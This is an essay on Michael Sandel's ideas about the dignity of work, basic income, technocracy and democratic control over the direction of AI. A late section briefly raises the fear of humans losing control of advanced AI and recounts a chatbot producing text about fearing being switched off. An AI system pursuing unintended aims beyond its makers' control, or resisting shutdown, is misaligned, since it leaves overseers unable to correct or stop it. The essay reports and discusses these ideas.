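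Even experts can find it hard to judge what counts as a contribution. Sandel cites Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, who estimated that only about 15% of financial flows in advanced economies such as Britain and the United States go into new productive enterprises. Acemoglu also wants tighter regulation of finance, but he does not dismiss the rest as useless. He said that a bet on roulette is useless, whereas a bet on mortgage-backed securities helps to price them, and the price affects how much capital goes into mortgages. The two professors agree about most things but cannot settle whether a derivative is a contribution, so a national debate about thousands of occupations will not be easy.

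Sandel's better answer was that governments could change the rules of the market instead of grading jobs. He mentioned the rules on share buybacks and speculative trading, and asked whether a country that believes in the dignity of work can justify taxing labour more heavily than capital gains and dividends. In the United States, the top federal rate is 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, before surcharges. Congress could close that gap without deciding whether a nurse contributes more than a broker.

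This also weakens Sugden's main objection. Like Hayek, Sugden thinks markets work by rewarding people for discovering what others will pay for, often things no committee could have known about. An economy that paid people according to their true merits would lose that information, and he calls Sandel's version of such an economy "deeply incoherent". A change in capital gains tax would leave nearly all of that information intact.

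It is less clear that a tax change would alter anyone's esteem. Earlier in the same conversation Sandel had agreed with Acemoglu that taxing the successful does not cure their conceit. He proposes instead to prevent some of the fortunes from arising, so that the people at the top "might not appear so Olympian". He also thinks that a tax expresses a society's view of which activities deserve honour. In the Atlantic extract he suggested cutting the payroll tax and making up the revenue with a tax on high-speed trading. But most people could not say what rate their government charges on dividends, and a message that few people notice will not raise a care worker's standing. A plainer reason to cut the payroll tax is that employers pay it when they hire a person but not when they buy software, so a cut makes hiring relatively cheaper.

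Sandel told the Harvard Gazette that a higher minimum wage, which Olaf Scholz had emphasised in Germany, was one policy consistent with the dignity of work. In The Atlantic he discussed a wage subsidy proposed by Oren Cass, who had advised Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Under this proposal, the government would add to a low-paid worker's hourly wage a sum based on a target wage. With a hypothetical target of $20 and a subsidy covering half the shortfall, a $12 job would pay $16. Both policies raise the worker's income and signal that his work is worth more. But a higher minimum wage, unlike a subsidy, makes him more expensive to an employer who is considering a machine.

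### Nostalgia for the factory

In Sandel's account, Americans without a degree could find a good job and support a family on it from the end of the Second World War until the 1970s. One objection to this kind of story, in the notes to the Talking Politics episode, is that we are nostalgic for an age that no longer exists. Trade unions were part of that age, and they had power partly because they could disrupt the economy by striking. If so, some of the respect industrial workers enjoyed was closer to fear, and a public conversation about dignity will not bring it back. Automation weakens workers further, because an employer who can replace strikers with machines has less reason to settle.

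Sandel's own example shows that even at the height of the American worker's prosperity, some workers in essential jobs had to march for respect. King was in Memphis because the city's sanitation workers were on strike over pay, safety and recognition of their union.

Sandel wants people to value work that exists now, and he does not propose to reopen the factories. The notes mention human care in particular, but carers have less bargaining power than miners or dockers had, because a carers' strike hurts patients first. The rules that Sandel listed for Acemoglu concern investors, traders and taxpayers. None of them would strengthen unions, and neither man proposed sectoral bargaining or seats for workers on company boards. This is a gap in Sandel's politics, because the people he wants society to honour have little power to demand it.

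### Income without a job

Acemoglu doubted that either a basic income or shares in technology companies would restore contributive justice to people who had lost their jobs to AI. Sandel did not respond on basic income and discussed whether society can steer technology instead. His view on basic income therefore has to be taken from his short answer to Hanauer, in which he said it would be good but not enough.

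That answer understates how much basic income offers on Sandel's own terms. People who can afford to quit can refuse degrading jobs, so employers have to pay more or treat workers better. Because everyone gets the money, nobody has to prove to an official that he is poor enough or has tried hard enough to find work. A basic income would also let people spend more time raising children, looking after their parents or running a youth club. It avoids the trouble over opera and heavy metal too, since no one has to decide whose contribution deserves the payment.

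Wage support during the pandemic also gives some reason to think that people's sense of their standing depends less on daily usefulness than Sandel supposes. He praised Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands for covering 75 to 90% of wages at companies that kept their workers on, whereas the United States relied on unemployment insurance for people who had lost their jobs. He thought the European approach affirmed the dignity of work. Yet many of the workers it covered were at home doing nothing for their employers. If the money protected their dignity, it did so because they still had an employer and a job to go back to, not because of anything they were contributing at the time.

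His theory also has room for unpaid contributions. On Pitchfork Economics he complained that elites had failed to respect what working people contribute through "the families they raise and the communities they serve", as well as through their jobs. Some of these contributions may survive automation better than garbage collection would, because a machine can do everything people want from a garbage collector but cannot replace a daughter's presence at her father's deathbed. But women have done most of the world's unpaid care for centuries, and it has seldom brought them much public standing. A basic income would give carers more time and security, but people who did nothing would receive the same amount, so carers could not take it as a sign that anyone valued their work.

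Even some people who expect to build the machines accept part of this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that a simple dividend "is not going to feel good", according to Quartz, and would rather give everyone an ownership share in whatever AI creates. Owners might at least feel that they were collecting what was theirs, but ownership would not make them useful to anyone. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* is closer to Sandel's position. It rejects basic income as a model and calls for policy to create new jobs, and broader forms of contribution, wherever AI destroys old ones. Those jobs would have to be worth doing, though, because someone who suspects that the government invented his job to keep him occupied will not feel needed either.

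Sandel is probably right that many people would want more than a cheque. That is a reason to combine a basic income with other things, and he has not said it is a reason to do without one.

In William Blair's *Luck of the Draw*, Sandel told Scott-Gall in late 2020 that technology would supplement jobs more than replace them, though it might make some unnecessary. By 2026 Acemoglu was telling him that AI was moving towards automation, and Sandel shared the concern. If most people keep their jobs despite automation, the usual problem will be that of the care worker, whose neighbours need her but think little of her. Sandel's proposals suit her better than they suit the lorry driver.

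## Who should decide what technology is for

Whether the lorry driver keeps his job depends partly on what engineers build and what companies choose to buy. Sandel thinks citizens should have a say in those decisions. His reasons begin with a complaint about leaders who present moral choices as technical ones. The complaint predates the current excitement about AI.

### Experts, markets and citizens

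Sandel objects to technocratic politics, which hands contested moral questions to experts or markets as if they were technical. He makes this complaint about pandemic school closures. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a closure would prevent, but they could not determine how many infections it had to prevent to justify the loss of a term's schooling. Officials made that judgement but presented it as science instead of defending it to the parents affected.

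Markets can serve the same purpose, because a government that measures contribution by pay doesn't have to argue about which work is valuable. In his interview with Acemoglu, Sandel also blames the liberal habit of asking citizens to leave their moral and religious convictions out of public debate in order to prevent conflict and coercion. He thinks this created a void, which fundamentalists and hyper-nationalists then filled. He is confident about this but doesn't compare countries or periods. Americans argued fiercely about abortion, guns and same-sex marriage in the same decades when, by his account, public debate was losing its moral content. His claim is more plausible for economic policy, where politicians of both parties defended trade agreements largely with forecasts of growth.

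Sandel wants to revive civic freedom, which means having a meaningful say in the forces that govern collective life. He contrasts it with a consumer's freedom to satisfy her preferences in the marketplace. She may choose among dozens of phones and still have no influence over whether her employer, her bank and her children's school let software make decisions about her. In the Harvard Magazine excerpts, he calls the consumer's version "too narrow to sustain the project of self-government" and says it leaves people feeling powerless. To a consumer, the cheap goods that AI might bring are simply a gain, but one of the themes the Center for Humane Technology lists for the Tristan Harris episode is whether democracy can survive if productivity becomes our only goal.

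There is a good case for leaving more to experts than Sandel's rhetoric suggests. Harvard Gazette's *Great promise but potential for peril* (2020) quoted Sandel on AI alongside several Harvard colleagues. Joseph Fuller, of the business school, said that regulators lacked the expertise to oversee AI and that the technology changed too fast for even well-informed legislators to keep up. The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to Barack Obama, thought regulators could oversee it if they understood AI much better, and wanted to put specialists in existing agencies such as the one for vehicle safety. If officials find the subject this hard, voters with jobs and families will find it harder. Each voter also has little reason to study it, since a single vote rarely changes anything.

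Sandel could answer with his own example of the surgeon, who decides how to operate only after the patient has decided to have the operation. This gives experts plenty to do without letting them choose the goals. But the patient relies on the surgeon to explain the risks, and with AI, many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that sell them.

### Is the direction of technology a choice?

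Sandel told Acemoglu that he had learned much of what he knew about AI and work from him. In his early papers, Acemoglu studied how much trade policy and technological change had each widened inequality. Sandel noticed that defenders of globalisation often said trade policy was political but technology was inevitable. On that view, nobody is responsible for any damage technology does.

Acemoglu's work persuaded Sandel that the second half of this was not necessarily true. People choose the direction of innovation according to their priorities. If Silicon Valley's venture capitalists set those priorities, he said, innovation will move towards automation. A society with other aims could favour tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. He concluded that the direction of technology is a legitimate subject for democratic deliberation.

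Sandel criticizes technocracy, but taking so much from an economist is consistent with what he says about experts. Acemoglu informs citizens that there is a choice, and they are supposed to make it. Since Acemoglu was also the interviewer, nobody in the conversation challenged the economics Sandel had learned from him.

The difference between replacing workers and helping them is not clear enough to support the argument. The Harvard Gazette's article has an example of each. Sensors replaced highway toll collectors, whereas software that plans routes for delivery trucks leaves employees free to do other things. But suppose 100 drivers each deliver 100 parcels a day, and better routes raise that to 125. The company can now deliver the same 10,000 parcels with 80 drivers. Whether it dismisses the other 20 depends on how many more parcels its customers want, which the software's designers do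 not control. Similarly, a program that helps a solicitor draft contracts may let her firm manage with fewer trainees. Citizens who want to protect jobs would therefore have to influence how employers use AI, as well as what investors fund.

Technology can also be inevitable in a weaker sense than laws of nature are. A company may be free not to build labour-saving AI but expect a competitor to build it anyway, so no company can change the outcome alone. Sandel says that technological change is no more a fact of nature than hyper-globalisation was. That is fair, but governments signed the trade agreements behind hyper-globalisation and could have written them differently, whereas thousands of firms in many countries are deciding how to use AI. A government can tax, subsidise or forbid some of what these firms do, but if it acts alone, it may import what it stopped its own companies from making.

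Sandel needs the idea of civic freedom to get from the claim that people choose the direction of technology to the claim that the public should choose it. The second doesn't follow from the first, since novelists choose what to write and hardly anyone wants to put that to a vote. But AI will change work, news and conversation for people who never agreed to it, and if freedom includes a say in such things, they are less free without one. Someone who thinks freedom is only individual choice could accept all of Acemoglu's economics and still leave the decision to investors and their customers.

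### Is there time to deliberate?

Acemoglu stood by his economics but doubted that it solved the problem. He said AI was in fact moving towards automation and empowering a few people to take over the public square. Deliberation might be the right response, he said, "but do we have the time?"

Acemoglu thinks the loss of meaningful work and AI companies' increasing control of the public sphere both threaten democracy. The second threat is more serious here because citizens already do much of their arguing on platforms that technology companies run. If those companies can shape the debate that is supposed to govern them, delaying that debate also makes it harder to deliberate well.

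Sandel conceded most of it. "We are not effectively steering AI in a democratic direction," he said, and called it an open question whether we could. He found hope in what he sees as a hunger for better public discourse, though he allowed that Acemoglu might think it a frail hope. Acemoglu replied that the hope seemed sound to him but the time frame did not, and asked whether society could act before the damage was irreversible. Sandel said this was the biggest question for him too, and proposed beginning even though it was hard to deny that the hour was late.

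That is candid, but he did not say who should decide in the meantime. When a decision cannot wait, governments tend to turn to experts, as they did over schools. They could also pass temporary rules and let the public argue while the rules are in force. For example, a limit on one use of AI could lapse after two years unless legislators renewed it. Sandel did not discuss this kind of measure.

Sandel also says little about institutions. He told Acemoglu that citizens must "create forums and arenas for meaningful deliberation" to reclaim from venture capitalists the power to decide what technology is for. He did not say who would convene these forums, who would take part or whether companies would have to obey their decisions. He wants people of different classes to meet in public pools and libraries, which might well make them less strange to one another but would not give them any power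 over what investors fund.

A citizens' assembly is an obvious candidate for deciding what technology is for. In 2016 Ireland chose 99 people at random to consider its abortion law, among other subjects. Voters approved a change in a referendum in May 2018, about a year and a half after the assembly first met, which is quick for a constitutional amendment but would be slow for a decision about AI. Sandel would like Harvard to choose students by lot, but he did not suggest to Acemoglu that a country could choose the members of such an assembly that way.

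### Communities that oppress

Acemoglu also worried about what communities do to their own members. He said he agreed with 90% of what Sandel said about community and wanted to probe the other 10%. Some religious communities in the United States and Europe use social pressure or indoctrination to stop young people from leaving. Others are hostile to anyone who lives openly as a gay person or an atheist. Sandel thinks civic freedom requires a common life, with traditions and projects people can argue about, so he has to explain what protects a member who doesn't want to take part. Acemoglu said he had not found a satisfying answer in the work of Sandel or several other thinkers who stress community.

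Sandel agreed that there was no easy answer. He said that community has a dark side and that people have committed many atrocities in the name of conformity. He thought the best protection was to nurture pluralistic communities whose members keep arguing about what their traditions require. Acemoglu wanted firmer protection, with a core of individual freedoms that no community may suppress. He argued that diverse communities can survive together only if each respects those freedoms. But he also accused progressives of trying to erase community values that conflict with their own.

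Sandel replied that individual rights are indispensable, but doubted that anyone could justify them without some idea of the good life. His example was free speech, which matters partly because citizens need it to criticise the government and challenge the majority. This argument works well for speech, but gives much less protection to someone who wants to leave a sect quietly, or to live with a partner of the same sex, and never intends to say anything political. Sandel could defend that person by appealing to other goods, such as love or integrity, but the community may understand those goods differently. Acemoglu's fixed freedoms would protect the person even if the community rejected that defence.

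Decisions about technology raise the same problem when they benefit the majority but harm a minority. In July 2020 Sandel led an online discussion with 18 members of the community around the Chautauqua Institution, a centre for summer lectures in New York State. According to The Chautauquan Daily, they split evenly on using mobile phone data to trace Covid-19 infections. Sandel asked the supporters whether they would also use the data to enforce stay-at-home orders. Later he told the group to assume that predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen, reduces crime. Eight people supported it and ten opposed it. One opponent said that such software learns from historical records and could be biased against minority communities.

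The discussion is typical of Sandel's method of moving from case to case to test whether people will stick to the principle they have just defended. But if two of the ten opponents had changed their minds, a majority would have supported predictive policing, and nobody had to ask the residents of the neighbourhoods where police would spend more time. A real forum would need rules about who takes part and probably some limits on what it could decide.

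### Biased algorithms and human judgement

Sandel's criticism of algorithms resembles his criticism of technocrats. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2020 that AI raised three main ethical concerns: privacy and surveillance, bias and discrimination, and the role of human judgement. Many of the algorithms that help decide who gets parole, a job or a home reproduce society's existing biases. He added that AI gives these biases "a kind of scientific credibility" because its predictions seem objective.

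Fuller thought the alarm was overstated. Human recruiters have always been biased, he said, and careful use of software that screens CVs could let employers consider a wider range of applicants. At Chautauqua, Sandel himself had put the case for the machine. Judges' decisions change before and after lunch, he said, but "the algorithm doesn't eat lunch". (The best-known evidence about hungry judges, from Israeli parole hearings, is disputed, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come up just before the breaks.)

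Fuller is right to compare a program with the people who would otherwise decide. A biased program may still be fairer than they are, and it is easier to test, since an employer can run the same CV through it under different names. But Sandel's point about credibility still holds. A prisoner's lawyer can challenge an official who says she has a bad feeling about the prisoner, but may find it harder to argue with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, a society would still have to decide how many people who would have stayed out of trouble it should keep in prison to prevent one crime. Statisticians cannot answer that question, just as epidemiologists could not say what a term of school was worth.

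Sandel thought the hardest question was whether smart machines can outthink us or whether some elements of human judgement are indispensable. Both could be true, since a machine might predict reoffending better than any judge, and a prisoner might still deserve a decision from a person who can listen to him and answer for the result. AI has become far more capable since 2020, so Sandel would do better to defend human judgement for that reason than to argue that humans think better than machines.

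### The virtual and the actual

By January 2024 Sandel was treating bias as one of four familiar worries about AI, along with lost jobs, the end of privacy and damage to democracy. He listed them at Davos and again at Harvard that month, then asked whether technology will change what it means to be human.

Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024) describes the Harvard event. Sandel showed a clip of Harrison Ford, whom AI had made to look 40 years younger for an Indiana Jones film. A student objected that this reinforced the idea that something is wrong with ageing, and Sandel asked whether it would be all right to make a young actor look older. In another clip, the actor Michael B. Jordan told Sandel that he disliked the idea of using AI to bring back the late Sidney Poitier, because Poitier would not have chosen to do it. When Sandel asked what he would think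 if Poitier had consented, Jordan was still troubled and eventually said the performance would lack authenticity.

Sandel set aside the problem of consent and found an objection that consumer freedom cannot explain. If Poitier had agreed and the audience knew what it was watching, everyone would have got what they chose. But Sandel showed only that the unease remained, and people have been uneasy about many new technologies before getting used to them.

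Sandel has a better argument in a case from his Davos session. Companies hope to build digital avatars of dead people from their emails, social media posts and other personal data, so that relatives can keep talking to them. He worried that people might mistake virtual community and connection for the real thing. An avatar of a dead father may produce exactly the words he would have used, but he is not speaking, and nothing his daughter tells it will reach him. The avatar may serve her perfectly well if she only wants to be reminded of him, but it does not give her his company, however convincing it is.

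At Davos, Sandel asked people whether they would trust a matchmaking app or their parents more to find them a partner. One woman chose the app because she thought it would know more about her. At the Hay Festival in Wales, in an episode of BBC Radio 4's *The Ethics of AI* (2024), he discussed recovering the voices of dead musicians and letting algorithms choose a spouse.

These examples are awkward for someone who wants citizens to decide what technology is for. Most people would let the daughter decide about the avatar herself, and would resent a public forum that tried to decide for her. The case for a collective decision is stronger when one person's choice affects what is available to others, for instance if nursing homes bought chatbots and then employed fewer carers. Sandel's question about what it means to be human applies to both cases, but only the nursing home case clearly needs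 a political decision.

### Losing control of AI

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, with a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend and nobody able to stop it. Sandel did not include this danger among his three concerns of 2020 or his four of 2024, and he did not raise it with Acemoglu. The Center for Humane Technology does not list it among the themes of the Tristan Harris episode. Acemoglu did mention a sense that technology is "entirely out of our control", but he was describing people who feel powerless over the direction of change, and Sandel responded by discussing venture capitalists.

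Sandel came closest to the subject in a discussion with school pupils, which Lakeside Tatler's *Michael Sandel and Ethics Bowl Discuss the Morality of Sentient AI* describes. They considered LaMDA, a Google chatbot that had produced text about a fear of being turned off. Sandel said that such a fear would not amount to sentience, and later asked how people would feel about shutting off an avatar of someone they had known. He was interested in whether it would be right to switch a machine off, and assumed that we could. The pupils considered the idea that people can control AI because they built it.

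This is a real omission in Sandel's argument. He assumes that if citizens decided what AI was for, engineers could make it serve that purpose. If engineers cannot do so reliably, a democratic decision will not be enough. But the danger would give him another reason to want public control. How much risk a society should accept for AI's benefits is a moral question, and companies now answer much of it for everyone else.

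### Who decides in late 2026

The leading AI companies still largely set their own pace, and the bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced models have not become law. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Conti wrote in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (July 2026) that recent polls showed attitudes toward AI ranging mostly from ambivalence to horror.

Sandel is right at least that the process is not inevitable, since companies can choose their pace. The polls suggest that the public would choose differently, but they give little guidance about what AI should be for. A translator who fears for her income and a father who dislikes his son's chatbot can both say that AI is moving too fast, yet want quite different laws. They would need something like Sandel's forums to work out what they want. Congress can limit the pace before then, but it has not yet done so.
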